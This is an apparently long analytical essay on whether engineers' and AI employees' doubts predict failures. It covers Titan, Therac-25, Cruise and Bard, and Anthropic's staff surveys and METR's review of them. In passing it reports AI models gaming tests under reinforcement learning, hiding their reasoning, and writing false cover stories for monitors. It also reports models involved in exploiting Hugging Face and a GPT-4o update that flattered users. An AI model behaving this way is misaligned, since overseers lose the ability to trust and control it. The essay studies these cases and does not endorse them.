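The hull Lochridge inspected was not the one that imploded, so his report did not strictly predict the implosion. OceanGate tested the hull he inspected in deep water off the Bahamas. The company's director of engineering saw signs of excessive flexing in the test data and refused to approve the 2019 expedition to the Titanic. In May 2019, 16 months after Lochridge's report, an inspection found a large crack inside the hull. OceanGate fired the director of engineering soon afterwards, used the cracked hull for at least one more crewed dive, and retired it when pressure tests confirmed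 the damage. Lochridge's worry about that hull had therefore proved justified by 2019, and nobody had died.

Contractors made the second hull by a different process, laying and curing it in five separate one-inch layers, because wrinkles had helped make two small-scale models implode early in tests. Lochridge had left the company long before and cannot have known about this hull's particular flaws. But he had also objected to the way OceanGate worked, and the company kept working that way. Collier Aerospace, which analysed the new design, would have needed measurements of the hull's defects to judge how much they weakened it. OceanGate ruled out the non-destructive inspection that could have provided those measurements because it considered the inspection unfeasible.

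FOX 13's *NTSB releases final report on Titan submersible implosion* summarises the National Transportation Safety Board's findings. The layers of the second hull began to separate after dive 80, the damage grew after dive 82, and the hull buckled on dive 88. Lochridge had written about separating layers and repeated dives in 2018. The NTSB (2025) also faulted OceanGate's engineering process and its analysis of data from the hull's sensors. Lochridge's doubts about the process arose from the first hull but still applied to the second.

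Titan arguably belongs in both rows of the table. Rush was a builder too, and he trusted the vessel enough to pilot it himself. Risking his life this way showed that his confidence was sincere, but it was no evidence that the vessel was safe. He also had a calculation from Collier that the hull material could bear between 4.6 and 8.2 times the expected load, when commercial aviation typically requires 1.5. But Collier used material properties that OceanGate had supplied, and its calculation didn't cover manufacturing defects or fatigue from repeated dives. When Collier asked about fatigue, OceanGate replied that its acoustic sensors would detect growing damage in time.

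### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. The published record doesn't mention any worried engineers being overruled by managers, though people often list the case among disasters of that kind. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. They describe a manufacturer that stayed confident throughout, while a series of hospital staff and officials had doubts.

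Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the Therac-25. Its earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop a dangerous beam. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. A single programmer wrote that software over several years, reusing some older routines. The Therac-20's software turned out to have related faults, which nobody had noticed because the hardware prevented injuries. The older machine's good record was therefore weak evidence that its code would be safe without that protection.

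In March 1983 AECL analysed the new machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the faults that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It included computer failures, but apparently only those of hardware. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Even if both had been correct for hardware, they could not have shown that the machine was safe, because the calculation left out programming errors, the type of fault that later injured patients.

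The first known Therac-25 overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician that he had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it to a safe width. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical treatment is about 200.

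After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a faulty switch. It changed the design and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that it could not be sure of the cause. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic, Canada's radiation regulator and the clinic's lawyer each asked for an independent check on the position of the turntable that placed the right equipment in the beam. AECL did not install one at the time.

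A hospital in Yakima, Washington, then reported a possible overdose. AECL replied in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. It gave a hospital in Tyler, Texas, much the same answer in March and suggested looking for an electrical fault in the building. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Nobody traced the problem to the software until the machine overdosed another patient four days later.

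The people who kept asking questions were mostly users and regulators. At one meeting, AECL's quality assurance manager said the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When users pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. But not every user was sceptical. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. She had also grown used to error messages, which were common and usually harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine produced about 40 faults in the dose rate alone.

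Some AECL employees may have had private doubts. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information is available about how AECL developed the software. The programmer left AECL in 1986. Lawyers tried to question him, but the parties settled the case first, so nobody knows what he thought of his own code. "Confident" therefore describes what the company wrote and said. Still, if a regulator had asked AECL in 1984 how safe the machine was, the company would very likely have given a sincere, reassuring answer that included numbers.

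### Doubted systems that held

In 2014 Al Jazeera aired hidden-camera footage from the Boeing plant in South Carolina that assembles the 787 airliner. An employee had asked 15 colleagues whether they would fly on a 787, and ten said they would not.

Airlines had been flying the 787 since 2011, and its first fatal crash came more than ten years after the poll. In June 2025 an Air India 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. India's investigators reported a month later that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to cut-off within seconds of take-off, which does not by itself point to poor assembly. The crash means it is only loosely true that the aircraft held up, but a passenger who had taken the ten workers at their word would have spent a decade avoiding an aircraft that had no fatal crashes in that time.

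The poll was weak evidence. It covered only fifteen people whom a colleague happened to approach, not a representative sample of the workforce. They gave up nothing by answering no. Assembly workers also see mistakes that inspectors later catch, so they may overestimate how many reach the finished aircraft. Most importantly, the workers gave no probabilities. Someone could refuse to board the 787 because they correctly believed it was ten times as dangerous as other airliners, even though their chance of dying on any one flight would still be tiny.

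The poll could have been useful if someone had then asked the ten people who refused which part of the work they distrusted. Thiokol's engineers could have answered that question in a sentence. But even specific doubts from senior people do not always come true. In 2006 NASA launched a shuttle over formal objections, and the crew returned safely.

GPT-2 may have been a different sort of false alarm. OpenAI announced this language model, an early ancestor of ChatGPT, in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That release did not lead to harm on the scale OpenAI had feared.

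OpenAI's safety concerns about GPT-2 depended on a high opinion of the model's capabilities, and the company seems to have overestimated how useful it would be to a forger or spammer. The concerns were also the company's official position rather than dissent from its staff, so they are weak evidence of what individual developers believed. Critics at the time suspected that the announcement was partly publicity. The fears probably didn't justify withholding GPT-2, but they now look better founded for the technology in general, since later systems can write convincing text far more cheaply and reliably.

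Even that verdict is uncertain, because OpenAI changed what happened by acting on its doubts. The staged release gave other researchers nine months to study smaller versions and work on ways of detecting machine-written text. If OpenAI had published everything in February, there might have been more misuse, though probably not much more.

### The cases that nobody studies

The remaining cell, in which builders are confident and the system works, contains most of what people use every day. Almost nothing is written about it, because working systems rarely prompt investigations. The space shuttle's flight software, which never destroyed a shuttle, is a rare documented example. When Feynman examined it, he found that a separate group tested each new version as a hostile customer would. The group treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and such errors had turned up only about six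 times. NASA's managers were confident enough to suggest cutting back the tests, but Feynman advised against it.

A survey asking only "How confident are you?" might have found much the same confidence in this software as AECL had in the Therac-25. It would not have shown the difference in what each organisation had done to earn that confidence.

Studying only the systems that failed makes doubt look more predictive than it is. Suppose companies release 1,000 systems and 20 fail badly. Investigators examine those 20 and find that staff had expressed serious doubts about 14 of them, so newspapers report that insiders saw 70 per cent of the disasters coming. But nobody has investigated how often staff expressed similar doubts about the 980 systems that worked, so we can't tell whether the doubts were any use.

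| | Doubts are rare | Doubts are common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that staff had doubted | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Successes that staff had doubted | 49 of 980 | 490 of 980 |
| Failure rate when staff had doubts | 14 of 63 (22%) | 14 of 504 (2.8%) |
| Failure rate when they had none | 6 of 937 (0.6%) | 6 of 496 (1.2%) |

If doubts are rare, a doubted system is about 35 times as likely to fail as an undoubted one, and a company would be reckless to ignore the warning. If half of all successful projects also have a worried engineer, a doubted system is only slightly more than twice as likely to fail, and more than 97 per cent of doubted systems succeed. The 20 accident reports would be the same in both cases, so reading more accident reports cannot show which case is real.

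Real investigations probably make the distortion worse, because investigators search the records already knowing which part broke, as they did with the 737 MAX. Lochridge's report on Titan covered zip ties and flammable flooring as well as the hull, but only his remarks about the hull are famous. If Titan had caught fire, everyone would have quoted the warning about the flooring instead.

Memory adds to the problem, because after most disasters people have more reason to recall a doubt than to recall having agreed. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol had made a positive statement in favour of launching, but that some colleagues had since said they would have supported the decision. Those colleagues were probably telling the truth, since the admission was embarrassing.

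One kind of selection works in the opposite direction, because when managers act on a doubt and fix the fault or cancel the project, no accident follows and little record of the doubt remains. If Thiokol's managers had stood by their engineers on 27 January, NASA would have waited for warmer weather, and Challenger would probably have flown safely. Mulloy could then have cited the flight as proof that the engineers had been too cautious.

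## What have AI company employees said about the models they build?

Few of the doubts that AI company employees have expressed can be marked right or wrong, as in the table for shuttles and submersibles. Most concern unreleased models or dangers that may be years away. But some employees doubted a particular product shortly before its launch, and the later history of those products gives a rough idea of whether the doubts were justified.

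### Products that staff thought were not ready

Google launched Bard in March 2023. A month later, Bloomberg reported what staff had thought of it, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. According to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, which summarises that report, workers who evaluated Bard called it a "pathological liar" and warned Google not to release it. Others said it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. In February, before the launch, an employee wrote to an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. About 7,000 colleagues viewed the message and many agreed, though the exact number is unknown.

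Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, reportedly overruled her own team's risk evaluation just before the company launched its chatbot (PC Gamer, *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*). She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate.

The critics were right that Bard made things up. Android Authority recalls a demonstration in February, before the public could use Bard, in which it gave wrong information about the James Webb Space Telescope. Users found plenty more errors after its release. But every chatbot of the time made things up, and some Google employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its rivals. Nobody seems to have reported a crash or a diving accident caused by its advice. Google kept improving the product and renamed it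 Gemini in 2024. The staff's doubts therefore reflected Bard's quality in early 2023 accurately but were a poor guide to whether launching it would do serious harm.

In May 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission received an anonymous letter about Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, from one person who claimed to work there. "Employees generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public," the person wrote, adding that people were afraid to admit it. The Wall Street Journal first reported the letter but could not verify that the writer was an employee, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* reports that the regulator had the letter nearly two weeks before it allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides.

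InsideEVs reports that Cruise replied by citing an internal survey of about 2,000 employees, in which 94 per cent agreed that safety was a top priority. That result does not contradict the letter, because an employee can believe both that the company cares about safety and that its cars are not ready. If Cruise had asked the same employees whether the cars were ready, the regulator could have compared their answers with one unverified person's impression of what "employees generally" thought.

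In Cruise's first month of paid service, its cars got stranded, drove erratically and were involved in a crash that injured people. The letter had complained specifically about cars getting stuck, and that complaint proved right within weeks. The accident that ruined the company happened much later, on 2 October 2023, when another car struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The software misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise left out the dragging in its early communication with some regulators. California forced Cruise off the roads, and Fortune's *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise* (2023) reported that the company faced a $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

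The letter's writer could hardly have foreseen the fault in the pull-over manoeuvre, which appeared 16 months after the permit. The remark about fear of admitting problems was more prescient, given what Cruise later failed to tell regulators. In 2022 the commission could easily have followed up on the letter by asking Cruise how often its cars got stuck and who in the company was allowed to postpone a launch.

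Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic harm. Three people told the Washington Post this anonymously, for fear of retaliation, in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The tests took one week, according to The Decoder, which quotes one source as saying "We basically failed at the process." A representative of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that the schedule was compressed but said the team had completed them. OpenAI's spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

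Everyone therefore agreed on roughly what had happened but disagreed about whether a week of testing was enough. The model's later record doesn't settle that, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one however badly its makers test it. Nobody is known to have used GPT-4o for a biological attack or a new kind of cyberattack, and OpenAI's own report on the model, published that August, rated its risk in both fields as low.

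People came to associate GPT-4o with a different kind of harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. It had released the update anyway because the formal evaluations and user trials looked good, and it called this the wrong decision. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. The rushed tests of 2024 looked for catastrophic risks, so giving them more than a week would probably not have caught excessive flattery in an update a year later. The testers' unease in 2025 was much more relevant because they had used the version being released, but such unease is easy to override when the scores are good.

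### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

The signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

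The statement signed by AI workers names no model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause and were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

Even so, the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have prompted some of the signatures. OpenAI had recently disclosed the incident, which involved an internal research model and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The company told Fortune that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, but that wording doesn't cover models already released, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. Someone worried by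 the incident could have asked for a review of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a signature doesn't show whether the signatory wanted one.

The letter is also hard to read as dissent because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most employees who signed were probably sincere, but they risked little by agreeing with their bosses, and a few may have signed because their bosses had.

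Employees had taken a larger risk two years earlier. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024, complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His refusal is better evidence of conviction than any one signature on the 2026 letter, but no better as evidence about a particular model, because he was defending his right to warn people about the technology in general.

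Some of the personal comments under the 2026 statement relate more directly to current products. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misalignment (a system behaving in ways its developers did not intend), wrote that at the current pace new models would raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks, and he worried that efforts to reduce these risks might not keep up. A release committee could act on this concern by asking him which safeguard had fallen behind and for which model.

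### A resignation and an estimate of extinction

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first stage of building a language model. He resigned publicly in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build the technology first because they trusted no rival to do it responsibly.

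These doubts are about leaders and the whole industry, and Coxon did not single out a model. But he did claim that his colleagues, the people building AI, earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at over 10 per cent "within the next decade" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Ten years from September 2026 runs to 2036, while Coxon's period ends in about 2030, so Hubinger's figure is compatible with a much lower risk over that shorter period.

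Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. This is probably the more useful half of his reply, because his job gives him direct knowledge of the state of that research, while nobody has direct knowledge of the chance of extinction.

His percentage is of little help to anyone deciding whether to release a model. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1 in 1,100 per month for all the world's AI companies combined, though he surely doesn't think it is spread evenly. He could give the same figure if he were very worried about next month's model, or if he thought that model was harmless and the danger lay with a far stronger system in 2032. The figure also doesn't show whether withholding one model would reduce the risk, since a less careful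 company might release something similar.

The number also does not seem to depend much on inside knowledge. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Most of those researchers had never worked on a frontier model. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

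Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was writing in a personal capacity and gave no figures. If he is right, AI companies show the opposite pattern to NASA in the 1980s, where managers gave the lowest estimates of risk. Senior employees may be more concerned because they know more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its longest-serving people may instead have been the most worried from the start. Several employees who spoke to Mills for her report on unreleased models felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Those employees may work for a different company, or may be judging executives by their actions rather than their fears.

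Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Both companies had paused some training while they investigated incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

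### Models that outsiders have not seen

Mills reported more specific doubts about particular systems. According to her sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. The sources explained that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, makes it better at cheating wherever cheating earns a higher score. They also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the monitors. Someone with access to the models could check these claims, so they are much more useful than an estimate of the risk of extinction.

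Her sources disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. This disagreement makes the account a little more credible, because people coordinating a campaign would probably have settled on one demand.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Both replies describe what the companies are doing, so they can't be used to estimate how many employees share the doubts.

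Mills's sources cannot supply that estimate either, because satisfied employees have little reason to talk to a reporter. Such doubts now usually reach the public through anonymous leaks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who speak out, has documented 22 cases at AI and technology companies, 16 of them anonymous. But colleagues who say nothing are not necessarily confident. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a survey in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves.

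Some support for the leaks comes from people who gave their names. In September, Hubinger publicly quoted a line from an essay by Amodei saying, in effect, that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. As a chief executive about to take his company public, Amodei had commercial reasons not to write this, although talk of dangerous power can also make a product sound impressive, as critics said of GPT-2.

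*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that had already found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies in March 2024. The companies have released many models since then, with some real harm but no catastrophe. Blocking each release because workers were concerned would have blocked all of them, much as NASA's constraint on the O-rings would have stopped six safe flights. The comparison is imperfect because many of the workers were presumably worried about where the technology was heading rather than about the next release. The details about hidden reasoning in 2026 are a better reason for caution than the number of worried people.

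### What the surveys asked

Surveys can avoid some of this selection, but the best-known ones have mostly been about AI in general. In 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of an AI catastrophe, polled people working on long-term AI risk at several organisations, including OpenAI. In 2023, Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI safety, polled its own staff. The largest of these surveys comes from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from thousands of researchers.

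| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poll of AI risk researchers, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | How likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted | Median 30% |
| Conjecture, April 2023 | 23 employees | How likely AI is to cause human extinction | Median 70% for AI getting out of control, 80% with misuse included |
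| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | About 3% named existential risk |

Conjecture's figures are startling, but they are better evidence about who works there than about AI. A reader who commented on the results recalled that Conjecture's chief executive put the chance of doom at around 90 per cent and had founded the company to do safety research because he believed very little time was left. People who agreed with him were the most likely to apply for jobs there. The same reader thought that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence.

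Answers to the 2021 poll varied widely by employer, with a median of 70 per cent among MIRI staff and 26 per cent among OpenAI staff. Only 27 people, spread over five organisations, named an employer, so the OpenAI figure probably comes from only a handful of answers. The wording and the choice of respondents also made a difference. Another poll of a similar community at about the same time gave a median of 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, although it counted misuse as well as accidents.

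The organiser of the 2021 poll also used it to test his 2017 estimate that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved safety problems above 10 per cent. Of the 19 relevant respondents, 11 (58 per cent) did so on a closely related question. The sample is very small and opinions may have changed in four years, but he apparently overestimated how worried these researchers were, despite having talked to them for years. This is a reason for caution about the Cruise writer's "employees generally" and the "many employees" described by Mills's sources, which are also insiders' guesses about their colleagues.

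O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take their survey. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4.3 per cent of the number invited. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to talk of extinction, but asking people for their single greatest worry does not measure how likely they think extinction is. Hubinger could have answered "misuse" without changing his estimate. The survey is also weak evidence about what the builders of today's frontier models think, because 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations and all of them answered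 in mid-2024. Respondents in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

None of these surveys asked people how much they trusted a system they had built. Conjecture's employees answered a question about all of humanity's AI, and many of the UCL respondents had probably never released a product. Cruise's internal survey concerned the respondents' own company, but the published result was about the company's priorities rather than its cars.

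In 2026, AIWI has been running a survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI designed it with Coventry University to find out whether staff know of concerns that somebody could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their employers evaluate what they report. AIWI has not yet published the results, which should help show whether doubts reach decision-makers, although respondents choose whether to take part and need not name their employer. Anthropic is the main public source for questions put to staff about a particular model. It has asked its own researchers whether new versions of Claude could do their jobs.

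## How did Anthropic use staff surveys to judge its models?

Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether the model could do a junior colleague's entire job, and none thought it could. It asked staff similar questions about later models, and by February 2026 their answers were its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. Other developers may do something similar privately, but this is the closest public example of an AI company collecting staff judgements by a set procedure and using them in a formal risk decision.

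### A low opinion of the model was the reassuring answer

Anthropic pays special attention to models that can do AI research, because they could speed up the development of their successors until the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. When it began the surveys, its threshold was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 calls this a very high bar. A model might complete every short task that such a researcher gets and still not meet the threshold, because the job also involves keeping a project on course for weeks and working with other people.

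If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it strongly against theft and explain in writing why the model was unlikely to do harm by pursuing goals of its own. Soon after releasing Opus 4.6, the company switched to the higher threshold in its 2026 policy, which a model would cross if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

These surveys measured doubts about what the model could do, not about whether it was safe. At Thiokol, the engineers with doubts tried to stop the launch. At Anthropic, a researcher who doubted the model's abilities was helping to clear it for release, while one who thought it could do a colleague's job was giving a warning, perhaps without meaning to. Any pressure to give the convenient answer would therefore have led people to understate the model's abilities. Researchers may also underrate it because few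 people like to think that software could do their job.

### Why the surveys gained weight

At first, Anthropic relied on automated tests that gave each model small research problems. If a model did badly, the company could conclude that it lacked skills a junior researcher needs. A good score is much weaker evidence of ability, because a model can excel at short, well-defined problems and still be unable to run a project. Once models score above the limit Anthropic set, the tests are saturated and can no longer help rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

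One of the test suites includes scaled-down versions of research that Anthropic's staff had done. The company treated a score below 0.6 as ruling out that a model had reached the threshold.

| Model | Score on the suite | Staff surveyed | Part the survey played |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0.355 | 4 | Supported the tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0.604 | 18 | Shared the weight with the tests |
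| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.612 | 16 | Main evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.65 | 18 | Secondary to everyday experience |

The suite's designer chose the limit of 0.6 by judgement, so the tests had never been free of staff opinion either.

For Opus 4, the four researchers each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work and kept notes and transcripts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, they then estimated how much it raised their productivity and said whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the survey would help rule out the threshold if fewer than half of them said yes and their median productivity estimate was below threefold. It published a result only for the first condition. Four people are very few, but this was the best of the surveys in two respects, because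 everyone had tested the model deliberately and Anthropic had said in advance what result would count.

Anthropic's September 2025 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lists a staff survey, though the company placed that model well below the level of concern. Opus 4.5 was harder to judge because it had roughly reached the limits on the tests. Anthropic surveyed 18 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool, and none believed Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

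Anthropic also made less depend on whether a model had crossed the threshold. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report, which assesses whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work, for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That report was the main extra document that crossing the threshold would have required, so Anthropic could comply with its policy without deciding close cases.

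### How five worrying answers became none

Opus 4.6 scored so well that Anthropic stopped using most of the automated tests as evidence. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its finding "rests primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff". It changed how it chose the 16 respondents, including people from general research channels and infrastructure roles as well as heavy users. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so their experience could make the model look better than it is. But people who rarely use a model are poor judges of its limits, and Anthropic conceded that it had not settled how to balance the two problems. Anthropic also noted in its February Risk Report that some of the respondents' experience was with an earlier version of the model.

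The question had also changed. Respondents had to say whether better tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, so they were partly forecasting engineering that nobody had done yet. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it working through a long task.

Eleven of the 16 thought such a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic noticed that several of the last five had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for instance by saying that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with human help. The company contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could replace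 an entry-level researcher within three months.

Anthropic had good reason to ask about the contradictory answers, since someone who thinks a model cannot manage a week's work can hardly also think it could replace a researcher. But the people who answered "unlikely" could have misread the question too, and Anthropic describes no similar check on them. Respondents' estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, so some of the reassuring answers may also have been hard to reconcile with the same person's other answers.

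Anthropic did not strictly need the follow-ups. On the first survey answers, Opus 4.6 would have met both conditions of the 2025 pass mark, because five out of 16 is fewer than half and the median productivity gain was 100 per cent. But the company had set no pass mark this time. It wrote only that it would expect many people in most areas of research to say yes about a model that had crossed the threshold. If it had kept a fixed rule, it could have reported the five dissenting answers, explained why it thought some were mistakes, and reached the same finding.

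The written comments were probably more informative than the count, because a sceptical colleague could check them against the model's work. Staff thought the model lacked "taste" in choosing simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans in response to new information, and lost track of large codebases. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for junior work, and said it sometimes finished a week-long task in under a day with some human help.

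Ordinary use might also understate the model's ability. On a test of speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffolding and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic counts a 300-fold speedup as about 40 hours of expert work. A researcher who had used only the standard tools might not have known the model could do so much better.

Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any previous model, and it prepared the sabotage report anyway. The survey therefore had little effect on which safeguards the model received. It mattered more a few weeks later, when Anthropic used it in the February Risk Report to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

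### METR's objections

METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, examined this argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. It graded none as critical, but said it would have used that grade if evidence from outside Anthropic had not settled the main question.

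The most damaging objection, graded significant, is about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at one in a thousand would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. Even if all 16 respondents answered honestly and accurately, the survey could not distinguish a very low risk from one near 50 per cent, yet Anthropic was using it to support the words "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

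METR also doubted that the respondents could judge the matter well, because its own trials of developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. It was most sceptical that respondents could judge what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. This objection is harder to answer than the first, because a more precise answer is useful only if the respondent has some basis for it. METR asked Anthropic to describe what access the respondents had to the model and for how long, which would at least let readers judge how much the respondents knew.

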